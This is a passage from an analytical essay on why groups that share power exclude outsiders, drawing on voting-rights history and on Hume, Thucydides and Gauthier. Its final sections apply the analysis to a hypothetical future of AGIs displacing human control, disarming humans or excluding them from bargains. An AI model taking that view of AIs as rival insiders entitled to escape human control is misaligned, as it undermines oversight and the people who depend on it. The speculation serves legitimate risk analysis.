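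A wage of this kind is worth less if everybody gets it. A poor white man who shared a park with Black families would lose a distinction, though no money. This helps explain why insiders with little property to protect might still oppose any extension of rights. It is less helpful for explaining how the system began, since nobody could enjoy the distinction until others had been excluded.

### Guarding a valuable membership

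People who share power have a reason to limit how many others share it. Each new voter dilutes the existing votes and may tip an election, and each new citizen has a claim on whatever citizenship provides. If insiders also control admission, they will probably make it stricter as membership becomes more valuable. Athens tightened admission with Pericles' citizenship law, and the Cape parliament did the same as more Africans registered to vote.

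When insiders are divided, they can instead let outsiders in, because a losing faction may want new voters. Cleisthenes probably gained loyal supporters by enrolling foreigners and former slaves as citizens. The argument also applies to any group with privileges worth keeping, including an oligarchy, so it doesn't depend on insiders being equal.

Adam Smith made a related argument in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776). He thought slaves fared worse in Britain's Caribbean colonies, where planters elected assemblies, than in France's, where royal officials governed. A magistrate who protected a slave interfered with the master's property, and he would hardly dare to do so if the master was a voter or sat in the assembly. Smith pointed out that the first Roman ruler known to have protected a slave from his master was an emperor, Augustus. When Vedius Pollio, a rich Roman, ordered a slave thrown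 into his fishpond to feed the fish, Augustus made Pollio free all his slaves.

Smith's reasoning is plausible, but his French example now looks weak. Slaves died in huge numbers in French Saint-Domingue, and in 1791 they began the revolt that created Haiti.

### Slavery without equality, and equality without slavery

If equality and an underclass depended on each other, we would rarely find one without the other. Yet Rome had millions of slaves under emperors who had made popular elections largely meaningless. According to a review of Finley in The New York Review of Books, free people in Rome gained personal rights slowly, and slaves gained some rights soon afterwards.

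Brazil took in nearly five million enslaved Africans, more than ten times as many as the territory that became the United States. It was a monarchy from 1822 until after it abolished slavery in 1888. Its 1824 constitution set an income requirement for voters but no colour bar, and freedmen born in Brazil could vote in the first round of its indirect elections. Rich Brazilians therefore had a vast underclass without offering poor white men equality in return for their support. One likely reason is that many free Brazilians were not white. By 1872 the country had almost three times as many free people of colour as slaves. Morgan's mechanism may work only where poor insiders can be sure that they will never fall into the underclass and that its members will never join them.

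There are also many examples of equality without a large slave class, though most of these societies still oppressed or excluded someone. In the Swiss canton of Uri, male citizens met in the open air to vote on laws and choose officials. They also ruled the Leventina, a valley across the Alps, as subject territory. When its people rebelled in 1755, Uri beheaded the leaders and made the valley's men watch on their knees. Norway's 1814 constitution gave the vote to perhaps two-fifths of adult men, an unusually large share for the time, but barred Jews from entering the country until 1851. Neither Uri nor Norway depended on the labor of the outsiders it excluded.

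Vermont is the best counterexample. Its 1777 constitution banned adult slavery and let men vote without owning property, and the state never barred anyone from voting because of race. But the 1790 census counted fewer than 300 Black people among some 85,000 inhabitants, so white Vermonters had very little to lose by including them.

### A comparison of 131 places

We can't measure a tendency from single cases like these, though they can disprove a rule without exceptions. In *Racial Restrictions on Voting* (2024), Dharmapala, a law professor at Berkeley, recorded whether the law restricted voting by race in 131 places between 1730 and 2000. Most were states, provinces and colonies in the English-speaking world that had many European settlers and set their own voting rules. He counted only the years when a place had an elected legislature, which gave him 18,330 observations, one per place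 per year. A racial bar was in force in about a third of them.

Property tests declined fairly steadily over the period, but racial bars came and went. In 1730, 11 of the 19 places with elections had a racial bar. The British Caribbean dropped its bars around 1830, but about 89 per cent of American states and territories had one by 1864. Racial bars briefly vanished from the British Empire and the United States around 1870, but nearly half the places had them again by the 1920s.

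Dharmapala tested whether gaining power led settlers to introduce these bars. His first comparison used the American Revolution. He measured how much more common racial bars became after 1783 in the rebel colonies and the later American states, then subtracted the change over the same years in the American colonies that stayed British. Anything that affected both groups equally, such as a general change in ideas about race, should cancel out. His second comparison took every place where settlers gained independence, lined these places up by years before and after independence, and compared them with places where settlers never governed themselves.

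| Event | Places compared | Change in the probability of a racial bar |
|---|---|---|
| US independence, 1730–1835 | All American colonies and states | +0.32 |
| US independence, 1730–1835 | Without the Caribbean | +0.24 |
| US independence | Only places already in the data in 1775 | +0.32 |
| Any settler independence, after ten years | All | about +0.6 |
| Any settler independence, after ten years | Only places with records from before and after | about +0.22 |
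| Independence or a lesser form of settler self-government, after ten years | All | about +0.4 |
| End of property tests, 1730–1860 | All | small, not clearly different from zero |

A change of 0.3 means the chance of a racial bar rose by 30 percentage points. Part of the first figure reflects the Caribbean colonies becoming more inclusive, so the estimate that excludes them is useful. Before independence, neither the northern American colonies nor the future Canadian provinces had racial bars. By 1835, more than 60 per cent of the northern states and territories had one, while no Canadian province did.

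The American comparison is less precise than it looks. All the rebel colonies became independent together, so in one sense they are a single case. Dharmapala allows for this by grouping places into regions when he calculates his margins of error, but this leaves only three groups, or two without the Caribbean, which is too few for the usual formulas to be reliable. His standard error without the Caribbean is 0.0001, which is far too small to believe. The northern bars also began to spread only around 1800, after much besides independence had changed.

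The estimate of 0.6 is probably too high. It includes places like Alabama, which was already independent and had a racial bar when it entered the data in 1817, so nobody can know what it would have done as a British colony. Keeping only the places with earlier records cuts the estimate to 0.22, and the effect becomes statistically clear only after nine or ten years. This lower estimate depends on the American jurisdictions that existed by 1783, Hawaii after a settler coup in 1887, South Africa in 1961 and Rhodesia in 1965. South Africa already had a racial bar, so independence could not have added one.

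Dharmapala mostly recorded explicit racial bars, so he missed less direct methods of exclusion. *The Tools of Racial Disenfranchisement* uses the records of all 135,457 voters registered in the Cape Colony in 1903 and finds that Rhodes's tests had cut the number of voters of colour by at least a third relative to white voters. Dharmapala counts the Cape as non-racial until 1930. Counting Rhodes's tests as a racial bar would probably strengthen his conclusion, because the Cape's settlers had controlled their own government since 1872.

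He did make exceptions where the intention was obvious. In the 1890s Natal's settlers tried to disenfranchise "persons belonging to Asiatic races", but the British government objected to the wording. The settlers instead denied the vote to people from countries without representative institutions, which included India because Britain ruled it.

A revised version of the study covers 130 places, according to *Pan-Anglophone Data on Racial Restrictions on Voting* (2026), a post on a legal research blog. In the revised abstract, Dharmapala still reports a substantial effect of independence in the wider comparison but no longer mentions the separate test based on the American Revolution.

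### Did votes for poor white men lead to racial bars?

Property tests could have hidden a desire to exclude non-white people. If few of them owned enough to vote, legislators needed no racial bar until they gave the vote to poor white men. Nova Scotia fits this pattern, since it abolished its property test and added a racial bar in the same year, 1854. But when Dharmapala took property tests into account, the effect of independence hardly changed, at 0.57. He also tested whether ending a property test made a racial bar more likely, and found no sign that it did. In many places the bar came first, as in Ohio, which excluded Black voters in 1802 and ended its economic tests in 1851.

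This is evidence against the idea that poor white men used their new votes to exclude others, but it is weaker than it first appears. Dharmapala counts a test as abolished only when a place has dropped every property, income and tax requirement. New Jersey eased its property test and barred Black voters in 1807, and Connecticut did both in 1818. In his data, however, both states kept their economic tests until 1845, so his coding misses some of the coincidences that suggested a link.

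The result also does not test the arguments that start with exclusion. Morgan and Du Bois argue that a racial line made it safer to treat white men as equals, so they would expect racial bars to come before the end of property tests. Dharmapala makes the same point in a footnote about Herrenvolk democracy. He also found that places that ended their property tests had been more likely to have racial bars eight to ten years earlier. This fits Morgan and Du Bois's argument, but it could equally mean that the same kind of place favoured both changes. Patterson's theory and the argument about Athenian leisure concern slavery and political life in general, so a study of voting laws provides little evidence about either.

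The independence result best supports the claim that insiders guard a valuable membership, but it does not show that equality among insiders caused the exclusion. Every Caribbean colony in the data had a racial bar before 1783, when its planters had property tests and no interest in sharing power with poor white men. Independence made the right to vote more valuable to settlers and removed an imperial government that could overrule them. Dharmapala emphasises the loss of that outside check. He found weaker effects for lesser forms of self-government, which is consistent with his view but does not settle the question, because settlers under those arrangements also had less power to protect.

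### Coincidence or political bargain

The removal of property tests and the introduction of racial bars might simply have coincided. Moeller (2011) argues that American parties removed property tests for tactical advantage, not out of altruism or ideology. If politicians introduced racial bars for unrelated reasons, the overlap would need no deeper explanation.

Bateman sees a connection between giving poor white men the vote and taking it from Black men, because the strongest supporters of one in conventions and legislatures tended to be the strongest supporters of the other. But he does not think that one change made the other inevitable. In his view, both served coalitions that wanted to stay in power by redefining "the people" whose votes would count. In New York in 1821, for example, Black voters mostly supported the Federalists, whose opponents controlled the convention that imposed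 a higher property test on Black men.

Bateman's explanation is compatible with Dharmapala's null result. If a coalition wants two things and gets them at different times, the two will tend to be found in the same places, even though neither caused the other. Among American states and territories before 1860, racial bars were indeed more common where there was no property test.

*Democratic Exclusion* (2013), the dissertation that preceded Bateman's book, tests this account against debates, letters and recorded votes in the United States, Britain and France. Bateman finds that political rights were expanded and restricted together in all three countries. In 1829, for example, the British Parliament allowed Catholics to become members and at the same time raised the property requirement for voting in Irish counties from 40 shillings to £10, which cut the number of county voters by more than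 four-fifths. Most of those who lost the vote were poor Catholics, so a similar bargain could work without a racial line.

A coalition's choices about whom to include can outlast the coalition. *Democratic Exclusion* argues that once people have accepted a definition of the political community, politicians lose more by seeking support outside it. But the initial choice may be close, as it was in 1835, when North Carolina's convention voted 66 to 61 to disenfranchise free Black men. *Democracy for Whom?* (2026) argues that the founders of the United States also had more inclusive alternatives and repeatedly rejected them, as when Congress limited naturalisation to "free white persons" in 1790.

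### Equality as an argument for the excluded

Excluded people also used the language of equality to argue for their own rights. Colonial Williamsburg's *Who Voted in Early America* describes landless veterans of the American Revolution who protested that they could fight for their country but not vote for its leaders. In 1780 Paul Cuffe and other Black men in Massachusetts complained that the state taxed them without giving them a vote. The constitution that Massachusetts adopted that year had no racial bar to voting and declared all men "born free and equal". In 1783 the state's chief justice told a jury that slavery was inconsistent with those words.

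Several northern states set out to end slavery within a generation of the Revolution, decades before Britain ended it in the Caribbean. Yet New Jersey passed a gradual abolition law in 1804 and barred Black voters three years later. Pennsylvania and Connecticut passed similar abolition laws in the 1780s and later barred Black voters too. White northerners came to accept that Black people should have some protective rights, then withdrew the political rights that a growing number of free Black men could have used.

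The evidence does not show that equality inside a group requires an excluded class, or that it reliably produces one. It better supports the narrower claim that settlers became more likely to bar other races from voting when they controlled who could vote and no outside government could overrule them. How much more likely is uncertain, and nobody has shown that settlers who treated one another as equals were more likely to do this than settlers who did not.

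## How excluded groups have gained rights, and which routes would be open to humans

Settlers who controlled their own voting rules often barred other races from voting, but hardly any of those bars remain. Excluded groups have gained rights by threatening revolt, by doing work or military service that insiders needed, and by getting help from a stronger outside power. They have also gained rights when rival insiders wanted allies and, occasionally, when insiders came to think the exclusion was wrong. Each route works only under certain conditions, and humans living among much more capable AGIs would not meet all of them.

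### Threat of revolt

*Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) explains why rulers who fear a revolt sometimes give up power instead of simply paying people not to rebel. In the model, a rich elite initially rules a poor majority. Each year there is a fixed probability, *q*, that the poor get a chance to revolt. In the other years they cannot organise, and the elite gives them nothing. The model assumes that any revolt succeeds and the elite loses everything, though the revolt also destroys part of the country's wealth.

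When the poor have a chance to revolt, the elite can tax itself and give them the money, or it can give them the vote, which they will use to tax the elite every year. Giving them the vote costs the elite more, but the poor know that the payments will stop once the threat of revolt passes. If chances to revolt are rare, brief payments are worth less to the poor than a revolution, so only the vote will satisfy them. If chances are frequent, the elite will have to pay in most years, so the poor can believe its promises and the elite keeps its power.

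Suppose, with invented numbers, that a poor person earns 1 a year, and would get 1.4 in a democracy or 1.25 after a revolution. The elite's payments also bring the total to 1.4, but only in dangerous years. If people value each year's income at 90 per cent of the previous year's, an offer of payments in a dangerous year is worth as much as a steady income of 1.04 + 0.36*q*, where *q* is the share of years that are dangerous. When danger recurs in 30 per cent of years, the offer is worth about 1.15, less than the 1.25 from revolution, so the poor will revolt unless they get the vote. At 80 per cent it is worth about 1.33, so they accept the money. The offer matches the value of revolution when about 58 per cent of years are dangerous.

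A group that is always dangerous may get money instead of votes. Acemoglu and Robinson think this happened in Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party and built a welfare state while Britain and France extended the franchise. The political scientist Adam Przeworski objects that Germany had a broad male franchise from unification, so Acemoglu and Robinson have to argue that this franchise was ineffective.

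Russia fits the prediction better. Castañeda Dower, Finkel and colleagues (2017) found that when the tsar's government set up local assemblies in the 1860s, peasants got less representation in districts where they had rebelled more often in the decade before. But later redistribution did not match the model.

Britain's leaders spoke openly about the danger of unrest. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced the reform bill of 1831, said he was "reforming to preserve, not to overthrow". The previous autumn, farm labourers had smashed threshing machines across southern England in the Swing riots, and Aidt and Franck (2015) found that the riots raised support for pro-reform politicians in the 1831 election. The reform gave the vote mainly to the middle class. It raised the electorate to 813,000 but left some 23 million people, including the labourers, without a vote.

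In *Conquered or Granted?* (2009), Przeworski tested the theory that the threat of revolution leads to wider voting rights. He measured the threat by demonstrations, riots and strikes in 187 countries, and concluded that poorer men won the vote by fighting for it. Because hopes of reform might cause riots, Aidt and Jensen (2011), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, instead used revolutions in neighbouring countries to measure the threat. They also found strong support for the theory in Europe between 1820 and 1938. However, according to Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, the economist Roger Congleton objects that many mass protests have produced no reform.

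These tests concern class much more than race. Przeworski left out the United States because its states set their own voting rules, and only 364 of the many thousands of country-years in his data had a law that excluded an ethnic group.

### Work and military service

About 180,000 Black men served in the Union army during the American Civil War, roughly a tenth of its soldiers, and most of them had been slaves. The Union turned Black volunteers away until 1862, when it began to run short of white ones. In August 1864 Abraham Lincoln told visitors that without the posts Black soldiers held, the Union would have to abandon the war in three weeks. Like the Athenian rowers at Arginusae, the soldiers gained their freedom while the state still needed them. Congress freed their wives and children in March 1865.

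Few of the Black soldiers who fought for the Union got the vote for it. Lincoln said in his last speech that he would like them to have it, but in the autumn after the Union's victory, white voters in Connecticut, Wisconsin and Minnesota rejected Black suffrage in referendums. The wider evidence on whether military service leads to voting rights is mixed. Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues found in *Martial Origins of Democracy* that conscription makes a wider male franchise more likely, but only during wars. Przeworski found that the size of a country's army never mattered.

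Black workers in South Africa had more lasting leverage, because mines and factories needed them every day. Tens of thousands struck around Durban in early 1973, and the government responded with repression and limited reforms. Trade unionists used the reforms to build a movement that demanded political rights as well as wages. A single strike could still fail badly. In 1987 more than 200,000 miners stopped work for three weeks, and the companies dismissed tens of thousands of them.

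Wood's *Forging Democracy from Below* explains how repeated unrest of this kind brought down a government that could still defeat any one uprising. White employers had long supported apartheid because it kept labour cheap. After the townships rose in 1984, the government declared an emergency and arrested tens of thousands of activists, which led foreign governments to tighten sanctions. Strikes, boycotts and sanctions eventually cost many businesses more than coercion saved them. Executives began to meet the African National Congress, which was still banned, and pressed the government to negotiate. Formal talks followed in 1990, and every adult could vote in April 1994.

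Black South Africans and white owners could strike a bargain because they depended on each other economically. Black South Africans gained political rights, and white owners gained constitutional protection for the existing distribution of wealth. Wood argues that the transition would not have happened when or how it did without sustained mobilisation. The end of the Cold War probably also helped, since it made the ANC's communist allies less frightening to white voters.

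### A power the insiders did not control

Dharmapala argues that racial bars to voting mostly fell because of pressure from above. Britain itself had no such bar. Ignatius Sancho, who was born on a slave ship and later kept a grocery in Westminster, owned enough property to vote in the parliamentary election of 1774. The assemblies of Britain's Caribbean colonies excluded men like him until about 1830, when pressure from London made them stop. Voters there soon elected a significant number of legislators of colour.

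In Dharmapala's view, London only had to be less dependent on the planters, not more egalitarian than they were. The planters also had their own motive, since they hoped free people of colour would help them control the slaves.

The federal government later played a similar part in the American South. In 1867, at the start of Radical Reconstruction, Congress put ten defeated states under military command and refused to readmit them until they let Black men vote. In 1870, the Fifteenth Amendment banned racial restrictions on voting throughout the country. More than 1,500 Black men later held public office in the South. Extending the vote helped the Republicans who controlled Congress, since nearly all of the new voters supported them.

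The federal government intervened again in the 1960s. Louisiana's registrars could ask anyone applying to vote to interpret any section of the state or federal constitution. In a federal court opinion, Judge Wisdom called this test the state's most effective barrier to Black voters. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 suspended such tests and allowed federal officials to register voters. In Mississippi, Black registration rose from about 7 per cent to about 60 per cent of eligible adults in roughly two years. Civil rights protesters had forced the federal government to act, often at great risk, but they needed it to be strong enough to overrule Mississippi's government.

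Outside powers have also given many women the vote. According to Teele's *Women & the Vote* (2020), a conqueror or colonial ruler imposed women's suffrage in 28 per cent of the countries that have it.

### Rivalry among insiders

The most common pattern, in about 44 per cent of countries, was for women to gain the vote gradually, after some men already had it. Teele argues that male politicians in these countries usually acted when they faced a close contest and expected women to support their party. Conservatives were as likely as liberals or the left to be in power when women gained the vote. In Chile, for example, conservatives thought the Catholic Church's influence would bring them women's votes. Women's movements mattered partly because they showed politicians how women might vote and could help to mobilise women voters. Przeworski also attributes women's suffrage to electoral calculations.

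*Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* (Lizzeri and Persico 2004) shows that an elite can gain from widening the electorate even if this gives no party an advantage. Suppose half of a country's citizens can vote and each citizen has one unit of money. Building sewers would cost all the money and be worth 3 units to every citizen. One party promises sewers. Its rival promises to take everybody's money and give slightly more than 3 units each to almost a third of the citizens, all of them voters. These people are nearly two-thirds of the electorate, so the rival wins and nobody gets sewers.

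If everyone can vote, a candidate offering the same bribe reaches less than a third of the electorate and loses to one offering sewers. Members of the elite who would have missed out on the bribe are much better off, and those who would have received it lose almost nothing. The elite therefore has a reason to extend the vote even if people without it pose no threat. In Lizzeri and Persico's fuller model, some members of the elite still object, but a majority can favour the change.

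British public spending gives the theory some support. Life expectancy in large provincial cities was 29 years in the 1830s, and cholera spread from poor districts to rich ones. Local government's share of public spending rose from 17 per cent in 1790 to 41 per cent in 1890, much of it for sewers, clean water and paved roads. Spending on poor relief fell over the same period, although under the threat theory it should have risen. In defence of the threat theory, Acemoglu and Robinson point to the schooling, labour laws and higher taxes that followed the later reforms. Lizzeri and Persico accept that both explanations may apply.

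In Lizzeri and Persico's model, if there is no public good to provide and politics consists only of dividing a fixed amount of wealth, every member of the elite opposes new voters, because each newcomer takes a share. The size of the excluded group matters for a similar reason. They cite a study that found women got the vote earlier in American states where they were a smaller part of the population.

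### Moral conviction

Britain banned its own slave trade in 1807 and then spent decades trying to stop other countries'. At the peak, around 1850, more than 14 per cent of the Royal Navy's fleet was on anti-slavery patrol, according to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025). The patrols captured some 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people, but reduced the trade only modestly. The biggest drop came after Brazil, by then the largest buyer, banned the trade in 1850, partly under British naval pressure.

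Kaufmann and Pape, in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, estimate that Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade cost it nearly 2 per cent of its national income a year for sixty years, and that about 5,000 Britons died in it. Most of the people it was meant to help were Africans with no vote, no army in Europe and no other way to make Britain act. The campaign is therefore the best evidence that a dominant group will sometimes make large sacrifices for outsiders who cannot force it to.

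Kaufmann and Pape emphasise how rare this is, noting that the United States left Somalia after losing eighteen soldiers and that nobody acted to save Cambodia. In their account, many supporters of Britain's campaign were Protestants outside the established Church who wanted to rid their own nation of a sin, and for long periods governments needed their votes in Parliament. The campaign depended on strong conviction within a minority that the larger parties could not ignore.

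Disapproval alone did little to stop the slave trade. Many people in the eighteenth century were horrified by what they learned of it but did nothing, as the historian Christopher Leslie Brown discusses in Asterisk's *Making Sense of Moral Change*. When Parliament abolished slavery in most of the British Empire in 1833, it set aside £20 million to compensate the owners and nothing for the slaves.

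### How white southerners took the vote back

Acemoglu and Robinson assume that once an elite has extended the vote, it cannot take it away again. They admit that coups happen, but think it is difficult to exclude people who have already formed parties. White southerners nevertheless took the vote away from Black men in the decades after 1877, when the federal government stopped using troops to protect Republican governments in the South. They relied on violence and fraud at first, and then increasingly on the law.

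Georgia, for example, required voters to pay a tax of a dollar or two a year. From 1877 they also had to pay any unpaid tax from previous years, which few sharecroppers could afford. The historian J. Morgan Kousser estimated that this roughly halved Black turnout, according to the University of Michigan. In Mississippi, fewer than 9,000 of 147,000 Black people of voting age were registered after 1890, according to the Center for History and New Media's *One Vote Less*.

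Louisiana's figures show how quickly this could happen. 64 Parishes, a reference work on the state, gives the number of registered voters before and after new registration laws took effect:

| Louisiana's registered voters | 1897 | 1898 |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 130,344 | 12,902 |
| White | 164,088 | 74,133 |

Louisiana's leaders first shrank the electorate, then held a referendum on calling a convention to write a new constitution, which they won by 36,178 votes to 7,578. According to *The Louisiana Story*, white factions that were bitterly at odds united at the convention to exclude Black voters. Those factions had once had a reason to compete for Black votes, but by 1904 the state had only 1,342 registered Black voters.

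The Fifteenth Amendment stayed in force throughout. But Congress failed in 1890–91 to pass a bill to protect southern voters, and in 1898 the Supreme Court upheld Mississippi's voting rules because they did not mention race. Black southerners had kept their rights only while the federal government was willing to enforce them, and they had too little power to protect those rights themselves.

### What humans could use against AGIs

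At the start of a transition to AGI, humans would be the insiders. They own the data centres and power stations, staff the armies and write the laws, and AGIs would need them to build and repair machines. All five routes might be open to humans at that stage. Most would become harder to use as AGIs took over the building and repair work, particularly if AGIs also gained control of weapons and government.

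| Route | Condition | While AGIs need humans | When they no longer do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revolt | The excluded can impose heavy losses | Holds, if people can act together | Fails |
| Work and service | Insiders cannot cheaply replace the excluded | Holds, but for fewer and fewer jobs | Fails |
| Outside power | A stronger party that insiders do not control | Human governments could fill this role | Only other AGIs could, if they wanted to |
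| Rivalry | The excluded have something a faction wants | Humans have votes, property and legal authority | Mostly fails |
| Conviction | Insiders care enough to bear the cost | Humans can influence what AGIs value | Depends entirely on what AGIs value |

Even early on, a human revolt would be harder than Acemoglu and Robinson's model of the poor and the elite suggests. The model represents the poor as a single player, which leaves out the problem of getting them to act together. Humans would be divided, and many would earn money from AGIs or rely on them for medicine. Later, humans' numbers would stop helping them. Crowds frightened nineteenth-century governments because their members were about as strong and clever as the soldiers they faced, whereas AGIs could copy themselves and might anticipate any plan. If humans could still do serious damage, for example with nuclear weapons, AGIs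 would have a reason to bargain with them but also a reason to disarm them first.

Human labour would lose its bargaining power more gradually. Humans might have paid jobs for a long time if AGIs had more valuable things to do, but a strike works only if the employer needs the strikers. South African mine owners could dismiss tens of thousands of workers in 1987 but still needed Black labour to run the mines, whereas AGIs with good enough robots could dismiss all their human workers.

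The model suggests that humans should insist on lasting rights while they are strong. They would be like people who can revolt this year but may never get another chance. Promises of generous treatment would protect them little, because nothing would enforce those promises later. But the vote lasts in the model only because Acemoglu and Robinson assume that it does. A constitution written for humans and AGIs in the early years could later go unenforced, as the Fifteenth Amendment did in Louisiana.

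Humans at this stage may be more like White South Africans in 1990 than Black South Africans. White South Africans still controlled the army and most of the wealth, but they expected to lose power and negotiated protection for their property before they did. That protection has largely held, partly because the new government needed their skills and firms, as well as foreign investors. Acemoglu and Robinson note that skills are harder to seize than other assets. AGIs could take humans' land, factories and shares, and would need few of their skills.

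London and Washington could protect excluded people because they were stronger than the local insiders and did not answer to them. Human governments would be in this position only while they could inspect AGIs and shut them down. After that, the outside power would have to be another group of AGIs, perhaps one that humans had built to guard their rights. Guardians strong enough to restrain the other AGIs would be too strong for humans to restrain, so their protection would last only as long as they wanted to give it.

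Rival AGIs might seek human support while human votes still decided elections or human owners still controlled useful property. Humans would lose this advantage if the rivals agreed to exclude them, as white factions did in Louisiana. Lizzeri and Persico's mechanism would give AGIs a reason to include humans only if both needed some public good that politics with a narrow electorate failed to supply. Peace might be such a good, but protection from cholera would not be, because AGIs do not catch it. If a larger electorate would improve their politics, AGIs could also enlarge it by giving votes to more AGIs instead of humans.

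Few of these routes would leave humans much leverage in the end. AGIs might still spare humans to avoid setting a precedent that other AGIs could use against them, but humans could do little to strengthen that fear. Conviction could work even if humans had no power by then, because it requires only that AGIs care about them. Humans might also have the most influence over this route while they still decide how AGIs are built and trained.

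The cost of supporting humans might be modest. Britain gave up nearly 2 per cent of its income for people it could have ignored, and a much richer society of AGIs could keep every human in comfort for a far smaller share. A low cost would help most if some AGIs cared about humans and the others were nearly indifferent, since a small concession might then satisfy those who cared. If no AGI cared at all, even a very small cost would be a reason to stop paying.

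## Whether justice is owed to those who cannot resist

If humans had nothing left to bargain with, their safety would depend on what AGIs thought they owed humans. Philosophers disagree about whether the strong owe justice to people who cannot resist them. Some think that rules of justice apply only among those who mutually benefit from following them, which could leave powerless humans with no claim to justice. Others think that justice is owed to those with a certain capacity, such as the ability to reason about right and wrong. Humans have that ability, but AGIs might have so much more of it that they placed humans in a lower class.

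### Hume's weaker species

Hume argued in *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), that people value justice only because it is useful to society. By justice he mostly meant respect for property and promises. He imagined situations in which it would be useless. If nature supplied everything in unlimited amounts, nobody would bother with property. If people cared about strangers as much as about themselves, they would not need contracts. Justice is also useless when people are desperate, so nobody blames shipwreck survivors for seizing whatever will keep them alive. People need justice, in his view, because they normally live between these extremes.

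He then imagined rational creatures living among humans, so weak in body and mind that they could never make us "feel the effects of their resentment". Humanity would oblige us to give them "gentle usage", but we would not owe them justice. They could own nothing, because they would have to hand over whatever we wanted, and only our compassion would restrain us.

Since the creatures are rational, they could presumably understand a rule and keep a promise, but they have no rights because they have no power. Being useful would not give them rights either, since their masters could simply order them to work.

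Hume thought animals were plainly in this position. He wrote that Europeans' superiority over "barbarous Indians" had tempted Europeans to imagine that they stood in the same relation to them, and to throw off all restraints of justice and even of humanity. His word "imagine" suggests that he thought they were mistaken. He added that men in many nations had reduced women to something like slavery, but that women's charm and persuasion usually broke up the men's alliance and won women a share of society's rights. This was too optimistic, since English law still gave a husband control of most of his wife's property.

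Hume said that rules of property would be "totally useless" between such unequal parties. They would be useless to the masters but very useful to the weaker creatures. Hume could leave out the creatures' interests because he thought that a society requires some degree of equality, and so did not count them as members. His conclusion therefore depends on who counts as a member of society.

AGIs that took the duty of humanity seriously might still feed, house and heal every human. But they would decide for themselves what gentleness required, and Hume's example of the Europeans shows how easily a stronger group can abandon that duty.

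### The Athenians at Melos

In 416 BC democratic Athens sent 38 ships and more than 3,000 soldiers to Melos, an island colony of Sparta that had tried to stay neutral in the war between the two cities. In Thucydides' version of the talks, in *The Peloponnesian War*, the Athenian envoys refused to discuss whether the attack was just. They said that justice matters only when neither side can overpower the other, and that otherwise "the strong do what they can and the weak suffer what they must".

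The Melians therefore argued from Athens' own interests. They called the right to appeal to fairness a "common protection", which Athens would want for itself if its empire ever fell. They also warned that an attack on one neutral would turn the others into enemies. The Athenians replied that they would take the risk, and that sparing Melos would look like weakness to their subjects. They said that men rule wherever they can by a law of nature, and that the Melians would do the same if they had Athens' power.

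Athens offered to let Melos keep its land if it became an ally and paid tribute, which the Athenians said would suit both sides better than destroying Melos. The Melians refused, and the Athenians besieged them. After the city surrendered, according to Thucydides, the Athenians killed all the grown men they captured, sold the women and children as slaves, and settled 500 colonists on the island.

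Athens lost its fleet eleven years later. Xenophon wrote that nobody in the city slept the night the news arrived, because the Athenians expected to suffer what they had done to the Melians and others. Some of Sparta's allies wanted to destroy Athens, but the Spartans refused, citing what the city had done for Greece against Persia. The Melians had been right that Athens might one day need to appeal to something besides power. But their argument could only persuade rulers who took seriously the chance of losing power.

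### Justice as mutual advantage

Later philosophers turned the idea behind both texts into a general argument:

1. Rules of justice are terms that people accept because each of them does better with the rules than without them.
2. Nobody does better by accepting such terms with beings that can neither harm nor help them.
3. So nobody owes justice to such beings.

"Help" here has to mean help that the weak can refuse to give. Slaves in the American South produced enormous wealth, but planters took it by force and did not need to bargain with them.

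The philosopher David Gauthier developed the best-known modern version in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). As Cook (2015) explains in *Liberalism, Contractarianism and the Problem of Exclusion*, Gauthier assumes that people want only to satisfy their own preferences. Each can gain by cooperating, but each may be tempted to cheat, and if everyone expects cheating, they all lose. So it is rational to keep agreements with people who can be trusted to keep theirs.

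Gauthier also proposed a rule for dividing the gains from cooperation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a farmer produces 100 units alone, a herder produces 10 alone, and together they produce 130, which leaves 20 extra units to divide. The farmer can claim at most 120 without leaving the herder worse off than working alone, and the herder can claim at most 30. Gauthier measures each side's concession as the fraction of its possible gain that it gives up. He thinks rational bargainers will make the largest such fraction as small as possible. Here each gives up half of a possible 20-unit gain, so the farmer gets 110 and the herder gets 20.

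The herder gets an equal share of the gains even though he started with much less. But if the two could produce only 110 together, there would be no gain to divide, and the farmer would have no reason to deal with the herder.

The farmer might also consider taking the herder's 10 units by force and bargaining afterwards. Gauthier rules this out, because nobody may bring to the bargain what they gained by making others worse off. According to Cook, Gauthier's reason is that the victims would comply only under threat, making the bargain unstable and hard to enforce. That is a good reason for people who find coercion difficult, but it doesn't protect anyone from someone who can coerce them easily.

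Gauthier accepted that when one party is stronger, it may do best by coercing the other, and that his theory would then give it no reason to refrain. He observed that humans benefit from horses without cooperating with them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who write about the dangers of AI, similarly expect AIs to bargain with one another and leave humans out.

The theory also seems to exclude many humans from justice today, including people too disabled or frail to contribute anything. Gauthier answered that our moral convictions may be wrong. Cook grants that most people's neglect of the global poor and the severely disabled may vindicate Gauthier's honesty. But it would be odd to infer from how people behave that they owe the neglected nothing.

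### Objections to the argument

Critics of mutual advantage mostly attack its account of what justice is for. Lister (2010) traces the dispute in *Justice and Reciprocity*. Brian Barry objected that a much stronger side can dominate instead of cooperating, so the theory permits rules that are intuitively deeply unjust. In 1990, Allen Buchanan named the view "justice as self-interested reciprocity" and contrasted it with "subject-centered" justice, which bases rights on features of the person, such as needs, rather than on the power to contribute or retaliate. Martha Nussbaum argued in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006) that people live together partly out of sympathy and a love of justice, so a theory need not begin from each person's gain.

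These are good reasons to think that mutual advantage is a poor account of justice. But they give a purely selfish agent no motive to behave better, and Gauthier was trying to supply one. An AGI that cared only about its own goals could agree with Barry about what "justice" means without changing its behavior.

Others accept that justice must benefit those who practice it, but argue that treating the weak justly does so. In Christopher Morris's version, people who care about children and the disabled refuse to cooperate with anyone who mistreats them, so even selfish people have a reason to treat them well. Cook replies that the weak then depend on other people's concern, and that those who care must be altruistic enough to give up profitable deals. Humans might still welcome this arrangement, because a few powerful AGIs could protect them, even as a minority, by refusing to trade with anyone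 who harmed them.

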